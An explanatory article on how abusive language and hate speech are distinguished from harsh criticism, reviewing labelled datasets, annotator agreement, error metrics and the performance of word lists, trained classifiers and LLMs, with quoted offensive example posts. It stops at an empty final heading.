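# Telling offensive language from negative opinion: how context decides, and how well classifiers learn it

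## What are offensive language, abuse and negative opinion?

Abusive language detection uses software to find posts that insult, demean or threaten people. Social media companies rely on it because their users write far more than human moderators can read. The software removes a post, sends it to a moderator or lets it through. Much of what it checks is hostile without being abusive. People complain about governments, employers, football referees and one another, often in foul language, and platforms normally let them. It is difficult to tell this hostility from the hostility that the rules forbid.

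Take four invented posts about an invented politician, Minister Varo.

| Post | Rude? | Negative? | Abusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minister Varo's housing plan will push rents up. She should withdraw it." | No | Yes | No |
| "Varo's housing plan is a fucking disaster. Withdraw the damn thing." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Varo is a brainless pig." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "With respect, people of Minister Varo's ethnic background have never been suited to positions of trust." | No | Yes | Yes |

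All four posts are negative, so a program that measured only how unfavourable a post is would treat them alike. Rude wording does not separate them either, because the post with two swear words attacks a housing plan, while the one that opens "With respect" dismisses a whole ethnic group. Rude wording is not always negative, since many people swear when they are delighted.

Offensive language is wording that many readers find rude, obscene or insulting, whether or not it attacks anyone. Abuse is language that insults, demeans or threatens a person or group. Hate speech is abuse of people because of a protected trait such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, though definitions vary. Criticism is a negative judgement of conduct, performance, policy or ideas that does not demean the people concerned. Negative sentiment is any unfavourable attitude in a text, including criticism and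 abuse. The target is the person, group, institution or idea that the negative statement is about. By these definitions, "brainless pig" is abuse but not hate speech, because it does not refer to Varo's ethnicity. The "With respect" post is hate speech even though it contains no offensive words.

Real material divides in the same way. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labelled 2,030 memes for both incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and intolerance (content such as prejudice, violent speech or stereotypes that disqualify a group). Half the memes had neither, 31% had both, and 13% were rude without being intolerant. The other 6% were intolerant but civil in tone, which is about one in six of all the intolerant memes. The memes come from a benchmark designed to be difficult, so these shares may not hold for memes in general.

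### Where datasets draw the line

Researchers study the problem with datasets of posts that human annotators have labelled, but they have never settled on one set of labels. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels of 18 English datasets and found contradictions. In one dataset, "hate speech" covers only threats and incitement to violence, while humiliation and insults count as "offensive language". Three others put all of these under hate speech. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) points out that few computer science papers state which definition they use.

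Existing definitions share a core. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. The four basic elements are a form of communication, a target, malevolent content, and some trait of the target that motivates the attack. They define offensive language as the first three without the trait. This definition excludes swearing at a flat tyre, for example, and is much closer to abuse than to rudeness.

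Institutions also tend to agree that the target must be human. In *Understanding hate speech*, the United Nations excludes statements about states, public officials and tenets of faith from its working definition, and notes that human rights law has no universal definition. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions". Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues leave out attacks on countries, ideologies and belief systems because people need room to argue about them.

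Three labelling schemes, each building on the one before, show how much the labels depend on the question annotators have to answer. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposes sorting abuse by whether it is directed at a particular person or entity or generalised to a whole group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. "Go kill yourself" is directed and explicit. A comment sarcastically praising a beauty contestant's breathtaking intelligence after a poor answer is directed and implicit. Racial slurs against a whole people are generalised and explicit. The paper's examples of generalised and implicit abuse include the remark that "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns", and a post that used "skypes" as a code word for Jews. The typology shows clearly why one kind of abuse is harder to find than another, but it offers no test for telling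 abuse from criticism, because it starts from posts that somebody has already judged abusive.

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, began a step earlier. Their Offensive Language Identification Dataset, or OLID, holds 14,100 English tweets, and annotators answered up to three questions about each:

- Is the tweet offensive? It is if it contains any profanity, or an insult or threat, open or veiled.
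- If so, does it insult or threaten a target?
- If so, is the target an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation, an event or an issue?

They judged 4,640 tweets offensive. Of these, 2,507 targeted an individual, 1,152 a group and 430 something else, and 551 had no target. The one-third share of offensive tweets does not represent Twitter as a whole, because the researchers searched for words and accounts likely to turn up offensive tweets, and half the tweets came from political searches. OLID is still in use. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) trains its classifiers on it.

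The first question is the weak point for anyone who wants to protect harsh opinion, because it puts "a fucking disaster" and "a brainless pig" in the same class. The later questions do not reliably separate them either, since an issue can be a target and an annotator might well record Varo's housing plan as the target.

In *I Feel Offended, Don’t Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) relabelled the offensive tweets in OLID for abuse, a narrower category. They define abuse as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend other people over their qualities, appearance, status, opinions or actions. Swearing at nobody in particular does not count, nor does quoting someone else's insult without endorsing it. The annotators marked a tweet as not abusive if it made no sense without its context. They labelled 2,129 of the 4,640 tweets explicitly abusive, 798 implicitly abusive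 and 1,713 (37%) not abusive.

Most of those 1,713 tweets were not stray swear words, since the original annotators had recorded a target for 1,361 of them. A harsh tweet can therefore have a target without being abusive, although some of the gap must come from the cautious rule about missing context. All 9,460 tweets that OLID counts as inoffensive stayed "not abusive" in the relabelling, so any polite slight of the "With respect" kind that the original annotators overlooked remains among them.

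Later researchers do not always keep these distinctions. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) pools sixteen datasets in four languages under two labels, hate and neutral. It counts "offensive" posts from three datasets as hate, along with everything that Caselli and colleagues called abuse, explicit or implicit. Pooling gives a program more examples to learn from, but also trains it to label a personal insult and an attack on a people the same way.

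### How a program learns the difference

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as abusive or not abusive. To train one, researchers collect posts, have annotators label them, and set some aside for testing. For each remaining post, the program predicts a label, compares it with the annotator's, and adjusts its internal numbers to make later predictions slightly more accurate. After many rounds, the researchers run it on the posts they set aside and count its mistakes. The program learns what counts as abuse only from the labels, so if the annotators treated swearing as abuse, it will too.

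Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no, and someone then has to choose, often casually, the score at which a post counts as abusive. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective on a widely used, now-closed scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The service returned six scores per text, but researchers mostly used only the "toxicity" score and chose whatever threshold suited them.

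A large language model (LLM), the kind of general text model behind chatbots, can classify posts from written instructions. A platform that changes its policy can therefore rewrite a paragraph of instructions instead of relabelling thousands of posts. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs a definition of hate speech and some examples, then asked them to label each tweet. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to derogate, humiliate or insult its members.

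But the same written definition can produce very different labels. Reiter and colleagues kept their definition constant and varied small details of the set-up, such as whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Across models and set-ups, the share of the same 3,000 tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while the older GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

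The wording of the definition can improve a classifier's accuracy on some posts and reduce it on others. Melis and colleagues added an exception stating that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, even when offensive. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a 35% error rate on harmless posts that look hateful when the prompt contained no definition, and 23% when it contained the definition with this exception. However, its error rate on hate speech in disguised spelling rose from 21% to 29%.

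### Counting errors and agreement

That trade-off has standard measures, and a small example illustrates most of them. Suppose an annotator finds 20 of 100 posts abusive, and a classifier then flags 25.

| | Annotator: abusive | Annotator: not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 15 | 10 |
| Classifier lets it through | 5 | 70 |

The 10 harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives. The 5 abusive posts that it let through are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier found, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1:

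F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

Accuracy would be 85%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 80%. If only 1 post in 100 were abusive and the classifier kept the same error rates, it would flag about 1,240 posts wrongly and 75 correctly in every 10,000.

Removing legitimate opinion harms the speaker and the readers who never see the argument, while leaving abuse up harms the person or group under attack. An overall accuracy score can hide who is harmed more. Herrmann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, on plain hateful-or-not labels, and it classified 77% of memes correctly. GPT-5.1 classified 80% correctly without special training. Yet Qwen missed 58% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.1 missed 17% and wrongly flagged 22%. If a platform removed whatever the model flagged, nearly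 all of the harm from Qwen's errors would fall on the people the memes attack, whereas GPT-5.1 would remove more than one in five harmless memes. When the researchers trained Qwen on their separate labels for tone and content, it missed 36% of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest.

All of these figures treat the annotator as right, and annotators disagree. Chance-corrected agreement measures by how much. Suppose that a second annotator, and not a classifier, had flagged those 25 posts. The two people agree on 85 posts out of 100. But one calls 20% of posts abusive and the other 25%, so if both had labelled at random at those rates they would still have agreed on about 65: 5 as abusive (0.20 × 0.25) and 60 as harmless (0.80 × 0.75). Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

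kappa = (85 − 65) / (100 − 65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can also handle missing labels.

Caselli and colleagues measured their own agreement on 100 tweets. Three of them labelled the tweets separately and reached a kappa of 0.61. After discussing the cases, they labelled the same tweets again and reached 0.86. The higher score shows that annotators can come to agree after hearing each other's reasons, but not that people who hadn't discussed the tweets would agree. Much of the disagreement was over whether a tweet expressed a negative stance or implicit abuse. For example, one tweet remarked sarcastically that gun control should mean guarding one's firearms from thieves and children. Only one annotator initially labelled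 it implicit abuse, but the group adopted that label after the discussion.

A classifier can agree with human coders almost as well as they agree with each other and still miss many of the cases they identify. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used GPT-4.1 to find severely uncivil tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. They checked it on 1,195 tweets, deliberately over-representing borderline cases. Kappa was 0.74 between the model and the human coders, and 0.77 between the two main coders. The model's F1 was 0.73, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.65, so it missed about a third of the tweets that people judged severely uncivil.

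### What the text leaves out

Some of this disagreement is about facts that no amount of careful reading will supply. One tweet that Caselli and colleagues examined reads, in full, "I miss you bitch!!" after a username. They marked it not abusive because they could not tell whether it was a threat or ordinary talk between friends. Five kinds of context can change such a judgement:

- "A pack of liars" is an accusation when the target is a cabinet, and abuse when the target is an ethnic group.
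- A slur that demeans people when an outsider is the speaker can be a greeting between members of the group.
- "What a genius" is praise in a conversation about a prize and mockery in one about a blunder.
- A curse that hardly registers in one country can be a grave insult in another.
- A nickname for a party's supporters may be a stale joke at a quiet political moment and a threat in a week when crowds are attacking them.

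## Can the words alone tell an insult from a harsh judgement?

All five kinds of context lie outside the post, but this section considers the wording alone. People use negative words like "idiot" to insult someone and negative words like "disappointing" to report a judgement. If enough words clearly had one use or the other, software could sort posts with a word list.

### Which negative words are abusive?

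Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, treated abusive words as a subset of negative words and tried to identify them automatically. They drew 500 nouns, 500 verbs and 500 adjectives from an existing list of negative words, then added 150 common terms of abuse because the list lacked some obvious ones. A word counted as abusive only if at least four of five native English speakers judged it abusive.

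The raters judged 551 of the 1,650 words (33%) abusive. Without the 150 added words the share was 27%, so most of the negative vocabulary can be used to complain without insulting anyone. The raters found 45% of the nouns abusive, compared with 34% of the adjectives and 18% of the verbs. A noun such as "loser" labels a person, while a verb more often describes something the person did.

The researchers then looked for cues that a program could use, one of which was intensity. Among strongly negative words like "filthy", 32% were abusive, compared with 14% of weaker words like "dirty".

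But people also use intense words about things, so a second cue was whether a word is harsh when aimed at people. To measure this, the researchers used star ratings from a website where people reviewed anything, including one another. A one-star Amazon review of a Halloween film called it "horrible" and complained of a bad plot. A one-star review of the comedian Bill Maher called him a self-absorbed loser, rude, arrogant and loud-mouthed. Words that appear mainly in negative reviews of people are more likely to be abusive.

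The third cue was whose view the word expresses. "Ugly" in "Mary is ugly" expresses the speaker's judgement, while "disappointed" in "Peter was disappointed" describes Peter's feeling. The raters found 33% of the words that express the speaker's view abusive, compared with 10% of the others, which makes sense because an insult normally expresses the speaker's own view.

None of these cues is decisive, since even among speaker-view words two-thirds were not abusive. Wiegand and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on all of them, along with dictionary definitions, information about which words occur in similar contexts, and phrases such as "called me a", which on Twitter tends to come before an insult. The best version reached an F1 of 0.816, averaged over abusive and non-abusive words. Calling every word harmless would have scored 0.40. They also ran the classifier on the negative words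 in Wiktionary, which produced a list of 2,989 abusive words.

That list worked better on unfamiliar datasets than classifiers trained on whole posts. The strongest of those classifiers scored between 0.78 and 0.90 on posts from the dataset it was trained on, but averaged 0.57 to 0.60 when tested on a different one. A simple classifier that used only the word list averaged 0.62 to 0.72 in the same test. Classifiers trained on posts learn whatever happens to accompany abuse in their examples. In one dataset, 95% of the uses of "football" were in abusive tweets because much of the sexism in that dataset concerned women and sport.

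The list did much better when the researchers removed abusive posts that contained no abusive words. Its average score rose from 0.64 to 0.80 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.73 on another.

### Abuse without the words, and the words without abuse

Implicit abuse is abuse without openly abusive words. In one post that the word list missed, a man says he would rather brush his teeth with sandpaper than watch football with a girl. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder argued in *Implicitly Abusive Language* (2021) that classifiers were failing on such posts partly because existing datasets were badly designed for learning to recognise them. They proposed dividing implicit abuse into subtypes and tackling each separately.

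*Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, by the same three researchers, takes up one subtype. It contrasts "Muslims contaminate our planet", which is abusive, with "Muslims despise terrorism", which is not. Both sentences contain a group and a negative verb with an object. The abuse in the first comes from saying that a people contaminates. Adding "contaminate" to a list of abusive words would not help much, because the list would then flag complaints about factories.

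Word lists also produce false positives. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told them that a word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hateful. By majority vote, only 5% of the 24,802 tweets were hate speech, while 76% were offensive but not hate speech and about 17% were neither. Some of the harmless tweets were collected because Hatebase includes words like "bird" and "Charlie".

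The researchers trained a classifier on these labels. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but it did much worse on hate speech, with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61. It labelled almost 40% of the hateful tweets as merely offensive or harmless, and more than half of the tweets it labelled as hate speech were something else. It mistook only about 5% of the offensive tweets for hate speech, but that still produced many false labels because there were about 13 offensive tweets for every hateful one. These scores may be too high, since the researchers trained the final version on all the tweets and then had it label the same ones.

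The classifier's mistakes depended on the words in a tweet. It found hate speech most easily in tweets with several racist or homophobic slurs. It classified a tweet as harmless that said only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had the right to be alive in the United States and called everyone else "foreign filth", but it flagged a tweet by a gay man who was delighted that an openly queer actor had won a leading role. Some of the labels were doubtful too. Workers had marked a joke about curiosity being "a bitch" as hate speech, perhaps because they thought Curiosity was a person. They also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive.

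How a dataset is collected affects which of the two failures a classifier can learn to avoid. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, searched three datasets for 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. One was the version of OLID that Caselli and colleagues relabelled for abuse. The others were Davidson's tweets and the larger Founta set, where "abuse" means only hate speech in both.

| Dataset | Abusive posts with no listed word | Harmless posts with a listed word |
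|---|---|---|
| OLID, relabelled for abuse | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) | 583 of 9,460 (6%) |
| Davidson | 22 of 1,430 (2%) | 3,992 of 4,163 (96%) |
| Founta | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) | 5,517 of 67,881 (8%) |

The researchers found the tweets in Davidson's dataset by searching for words on a list, so almost all the abuse in it contains a listed word. A classifier trained on the dataset gets many examples of harmless uses of rude words but almost none of implicit abuse.

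Caselli and colleagues marked 2,129 of those tweets as explicitly abusive, but the first row shows that only 764 abusive tweets contain any listed slur or swear word. At least 1,365 explicitly abusive tweets therefore contain none. People can be abusive with ordinary words like "slimy" and "moronic", and Wiegand's 2018 paper found that most existing lists neglect adjectives of this kind.

Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT, a text model from 2018 that was standard in this field, on each dataset. BERT strongly tended to label posts harmless when they contained no listed word. It often labelled harmless posts offensive when they contained one, though much less often when trained on Davidson's tweets, which include thousands of harmless examples. BERT behaved more like a word list when words and labels were more closely tied in the training data.

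### HateCheck's pairs

An ordinary test set can hide this habit, because rude words and abuse usually occur together. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of tests in which one often appears without the other. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, asking among other things what moderation systems get wrong. From this they devised 29 small tests with 3,728 short English sentences in all. Eighteen of the tests contain different kinds of hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain sentences that look similar but are not hateful, such as "I love immigrants" to match "I hate immigrants".

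The researchers made many of the sentences by filling templates with each of seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.93.

The researchers tested two versions of BERT, trained on different datasets, and two commercial services. The table gives the share of sentences classified correctly in 2020 by the BERT trained on Davidson's tweets and by Perspective, Jigsaw's scoring service. Perspective's results use its score for attacks on identity.

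| Test | Example | Correct label | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | "I wish someone could get me the fuck out of here." | Not hateful | 99% | 98% |
| Attack on an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | Not hateful | 88% | 95% |
| Attack on an individual | "You make me sick." | Not hateful | 28% | 85% |
| Attack on an unprotected group | "Artists are parasites to our society." | Not hateful | 36% | 63% |
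| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | Not hateful | 13% | 4% |
| Praise of a protected group | "I love immigrants." | Not hateful | 22% | 54% |
| Implicit derogation | "Immigrants belong in a zoo." | Hateful | 71% | 85% |

Swearing by itself was no longer the main problem, because both programs had learned that it is often harmless. Both did badly when a harmless sentence mentioned a protected group alongside violent or hostile words. Perspective caught 96% of hateful sentences built on a negation, such as one saying that a group's lives do not matter. But it also flagged 96% of the harmless negated sentences, so it was hardly using the negation. The programs also did poorly on sentences that quote hate to condemn it and on reclaimed slurs, which *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) finds are still a problem for the moderation model LlamaGuard 3.

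These failures came more from training than from limits of the text. In each round of *Learning from the Worst* (2020), people wrote posts to fool a classifier, and researchers then retrained it on those posts. The first model got about 60% of HateCheck right, while the fourth got 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the others right. According to the paper, some of the new training posts targeted the same weaknesses as HateCheck, so the test was not fully independent.

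### What LLMs do with the same sentences

Current LLMs reach that level without special training. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They prompted the models to look for hate speech but did not define it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful and the share of non-hateful sentences classified correctly, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. On the same measure, Perspective, the best of the four programs in 2020, would have scored 0.69.

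HateCheck has been public for years, so the LLMs may have been trained on its sentences. It is also easy in one respect, because its designers left out anything that needed context or that people disagreed about, including humour, and dropped the few sentences their annotators disputed. A high score therefore means that a model can usually classify a sentence correctly when its words alone are enough to decide.

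All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of them were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets. One was "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels "not hateful" but the models classified as hate speech. A platform that bans personal insults would still want to remove that post, though under a different rule. But a researcher counting hate speech would get too high a figure.

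HateCheck is less useful for testing how models treat criticism. It has hardly any sentences like a furious attack on a housing plan, so a model could pass every test and still remove such attacks. Its "not hateful" label also covers "Death to all capitalists", which threatens a group and is abuse by any ordinary standard.

The other errors depended on which group was attacked. Wang and Song compared 325 hateful templates across all seven groups, changing only the group's name. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. GLM had a smaller gap, and MiniMax had no clear one.

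Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Its explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women and caught others. A model's explanation need not reflect how it reached its answer, but the labels alone show the unequal treatment. Adding HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected trait, to the prompt reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance.

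In 2017, crowd workers labelled sexist words as offensive rather than hateful. The BERT model trained on their labels got 35% of HateCheck's template sentences about women right, against about 70% for every other group. The labels are a likely cause of that gap, but nobody has traced the cause of the similar weakness in LLMs.

Another of Hy4's errors could almost be called a disagreement with HateCheck. HateCheck labels "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" hateful, but Hy4 accepted it as political commentary. The sentence treats immigrants as unfit for office because they are immigrants, which supports HateCheck's label. However, it is phrased like an argument about policy, and no word in it would appear on a list of insults.

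Results are weaker outside English. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes a multilingual HateCheck with 36,582 sentences in ten languages. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues have since made versions in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese (*SEAHateCheck*, 2026). Local experts chose the protected groups and slurs, and native speakers checked the sentences.

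OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did best, with an F1 of 0.89 in Indonesian, 0.88 in Vietnamese, 0.83 in Tagalog and 0.80 in Thai. A DeepSeek model scored between 0.66 and 0.77. The models recognised threats, slurs and hateful swearing well. They did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to oppose it, and they also had trouble with negated hate and, less consistently, implicit derogation. BERT had much the same weaknesses in English in 2020. Newer models may well do better. The scores are not directly comparable with Wang and Song's because the measures differ.

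### One sentence through three programs

Another invented post about the invented minister reads, "Varo is not an idiot, but her housing plan is idiotic." This is a harsh judgement of the plan and, on its face, not an insult to the minister.

A word list matches "idiot" and perhaps "idiotic". A rule that flags any post with a listed word flags this post just as it flags "Varo is an idiot", because the list cannot represent "not" or connect an insult with its target.

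A simple trained classifier gives every word or short phrase a weight, which it has learned from labelled posts, and adds the weights up. Suppose the starting value is −1.2, "idiot" adds 2.4, "idiotic" adds 1.1, "plan" subtracts 0.6 and "not" subtracts 0.2. (These weights are made up.) The total is 1.5, and the standard formula turns a total *s* into a probability:

probability of abuse = 1 / (1 + e^−s) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82

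With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the post. Davidson's classifier also gave weights to phrases of two and three words. If "not an idiot" had its own weight of −2.5, the total would fall to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27, so the classifier would not flag the post. But it can learn that weight only if the phrase appears often enough in the training posts, and it would have to learn "no fool" and "hardly a moron" separately. BERT does not need a separate weight for each phrase, because it represents every word in relation to the rest of the sentence. Its scores on negated hate show that it could still fail to use that context.

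A prompt might define abuse and ask an LLM for one of two labels. The model can then apply "not" to "idiot" and "idiotic" to the plan, and compare the result with the definition. Based on HateCheck's results, a current model should usually get this right without labelled examples of the phrase.

Even a reader who understands the sentence perfectly needs to know what prompted the post. The first half defends Varo if the post answers somebody who has just called her an idiot, but if nobody had raised the matter, "not an idiot" may be a dig.

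## When does criticism of a public figure become abuse?

People who write to politicians online often have a complaint, and many insult the politician while making it. Anyone counting or removing abuse has to decide how to treat these posts. Most datasets offer little help because they label both angry criticism and birthday wishes "not abusive".

Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used separate labels for criticism and abuse in *DoDo Learning* ("DoDo" is short for "domain" and "demographic"). They collected 28,000 tweets, 7,000 for each of four groups: male and female British members of parliament (MPs), and male and female footballers in England's top leagues. Annotators labelled each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive.

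### Criticism with an insult in it

The researchers told annotators to label a tweet abusive if it threatened, insulted, dehumanised, mocked or belittled someone. To count as criticism, a tweet had to give a reason for its negative opinion, and the reason had to concern what the person had done. Saying that a player is bad because of his race counted as abuse, even though it gives a reason. Criticism could include swearing, as in a tweet that called a player's challenge sickening and asked "How the fucking hell is that not a red card".

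Insults were harder to classify. According to the guidelines, legitimate criticism must not use slurs or "aggressive and insulting language". Yet one of their sample tweets begins "And let's not forget that idiot leader we got" and complains that this has been going on for too long. "Idiot" is plainly an insult, and the tweet hardly gives a reason for it, but the guidelines class the tweet as critical because its dominant tone is critical.

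The researchers needed a rule like this because each tweet could have only one label, but it leaves a lot to the annotator's judgment. Suppose somebody writes, "Varo is an idiot and her housing plan will push rents up." An annotator who follows the rule about insulting language will mark this as abusive, and one who follows the sample tweet will mark it as critical, without either having misread it.

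A platform would face the same choice with larger consequences. If it counts any criticism containing an insult as abuse, it will remove many real complaints from people who are rude about politicians. If it goes by the dominant tone instead, people can insult a politician freely as long as they attach a complaint. Separate labels for insult and criticism would at least record when a post contains both. Herrmann and colleagues similarly label the tone and content of memes separately.

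The DoDo labels also describe a tweet's language, not its target. A tweet that praises an MP's immigration policy while abusing immigrants can therefore count as an abusive tweet sent to an MP, even though it doesn't attack the MP.

### How well people and classifiers drew the line

Annotators agreed fairly well about MPs (kappa 0.67) and less well about footballers (0.50). Different people labelled the two sets, so this gap does not show that the line between criticism and abuse is clearer in politics than in sport. Twenty-three annotators from a company that specialises in online safety labelled the MP set. They had passed a test of difficult examples, could ask the researchers questions throughout, and were mostly British. Thousands of crowdworkers, most of them in Venezuela, labelled the footballer set. Training, familiarity with British life and the subject itself could all have contributed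 to the gap.

The researchers then trained DeBERTa, a text model related to BERT, on 3,000 tweets about each group. The table shows how it did on another 3,000 tweets about the same group, drawn at random.

| Target | Abusive tweets | Critical tweets | F1, abusive | F1, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male MPs | 13% | 49% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Female MPs | 12% | 49% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Male footballers | 3% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
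| Female footballers | 1% | 3% | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The low scores for footballers are probably due in part to the less consistent labels. Critical tweets to footballers are also rare, so if a model mislabels even a small share of the many friendly tweets as critical, these can outnumber the tweets that really are critical. Many of the errors were confusions between neighbouring labels, such as critical and abusive. The models had particular trouble with sarcastic praise, abuse conveyed by emoji, obscure insults, and short tweets that made little sense on their own. The annotators had also seen each tweet without the surrounding conversation.

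Models trained on tweets at one profession transferred poorly to the other. On tweets at MPs, models trained on MPs had an average F1 of 0.68 across the four labels, compared with 0.58 for models trained on footballers. On tweets at footballers, models trained on footballers scored 0.65 and models trained on MPs scored 0.56. Gender made much less difference. Models trained on tweets at men scored 0.72 on tweets at women, the same as models trained on tweets at women. Models generally transferred better between groups whose tweets shared more words, and people criticise male and female MPs in much the same vocabulary.

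Adding just 125 labelled tweets about a new group clearly improved a model's performance on that group in almost every case, and adding more than 500 usually brought little further improvement.

### Why a third of the flags could be wrong

How much legitimate criticism a filter would remove depends heavily on how much criticism there is, so a moderator can't work it out from an F1 of 0.70 alone. Of every 1,000 random tweets at male MPs, about 131 are abusive and 489 are critical.

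Imagine a filter that catches 80% of the abuse and wrongly flags only 10% of the criticism:

- Abusive tweets flagged: 131 × 0.80 ≈ 105
- Critical tweets flagged: 489 × 0.10 ≈ 49
- Share of flags that are criticism: 49 / (105 + 49) ≈ 32%

About a third of the flagged tweets are legitimate criticism, even though the filter wrongly flags only one in ten critical tweets. This calculation is generous to the filter because it assumes that no neutral or positive tweets are flagged. To bring the share down to one in ten, the filter could wrongly flag at most about 2.4% of critical tweets.

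Male footballers receive far less abuse, but the same filter would do no better for them. They get about 34 abusive and 126 critical tweets per 1,000. The filter would flag 27 of the abusive tweets and 13 of the critical ones, so criticism would again make up about a third of the flagged tweets. The share is similar because both groups receive nearly four critical tweets for every abusive one.

A real classifier performed in roughly this range. Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024), in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, combined two DeBERTa models trained on the DoDo tweets and reduced the four labels to abusive or not. For male MPs, the combined model had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.65. Per 1,000 tweets, it would correctly flag about 85 abusive ones, miss 46, and wrongly flag 35 others. Even if all 35 were criticism, they would be only 7% of the critical tweets.

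These errors matter less when the purpose is to count abuse, because wrong flags and missed tweets partly cancel out. The classifier would count 120 abusive tweets per 1,000 when there were 131. The errors do not cancel out in moderation. Male MPs received about 302,000 tweets a week, so the hypothetical filter would flag almost 15,000 critical tweets a week.

### Who receives the most abuse?

To count abusive tweets, Burke-Moore and colleagues applied their classifiers to 45.5 million tweets sent to 4,602 British public figures between 2021 and 2023, this time including 3,000 journalists. The classifiers labelled 11.4% of tweets to male MPs and 9.4% of tweets to female MPs as abusive. The figures were around 7% for journalists of either gender, 2.5% for male footballers and 0.9% for female footballers. About 2% of the male MPs received half of the abuse aimed at male MPs.

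The difference in abuse rates between male and female MPs is probably smaller than it looks. In the test tweets, the classifier found 65% of the abuse of male MPs but only 56% of the abuse of female MPs. Correcting the measured abuse rates for the classifier's precision and recall gives about 12.5% for men and 11.2% for women, close to what the human annotators found. A researcher who had coded more than 10,000 posts by hand gives examples on the University of Oxford's politics blog of what software may overlook, such as asking a female MP "did you run this by your husband?" The question contains no rude words, and a hurried annotator might well call it neutral.

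The claim about journalists in the paper's title is also less secure than it sounds. In a statistical model that adjusted for how many tweets and followers each person had, journalists received abuse at almost 12 times the rate of footballers, and MPs at five to six times. But the researchers collected tweets sent to footballers for 579 days and to journalists for only 183. The model compares weekly abuse but appears to control for total tweets over the whole period. A journalist would then have about three times the weekly abuse of a footballer with the same total, even if the same share of the tweets sent to each were abusive.

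Burke-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they counted as abuse could be seen as very profane criticism, and they call the line between the two "fuzzy". Annotators disagreed more about tweets whose final label was "critical" or "abusive" than about the others.

### Do language models do better?

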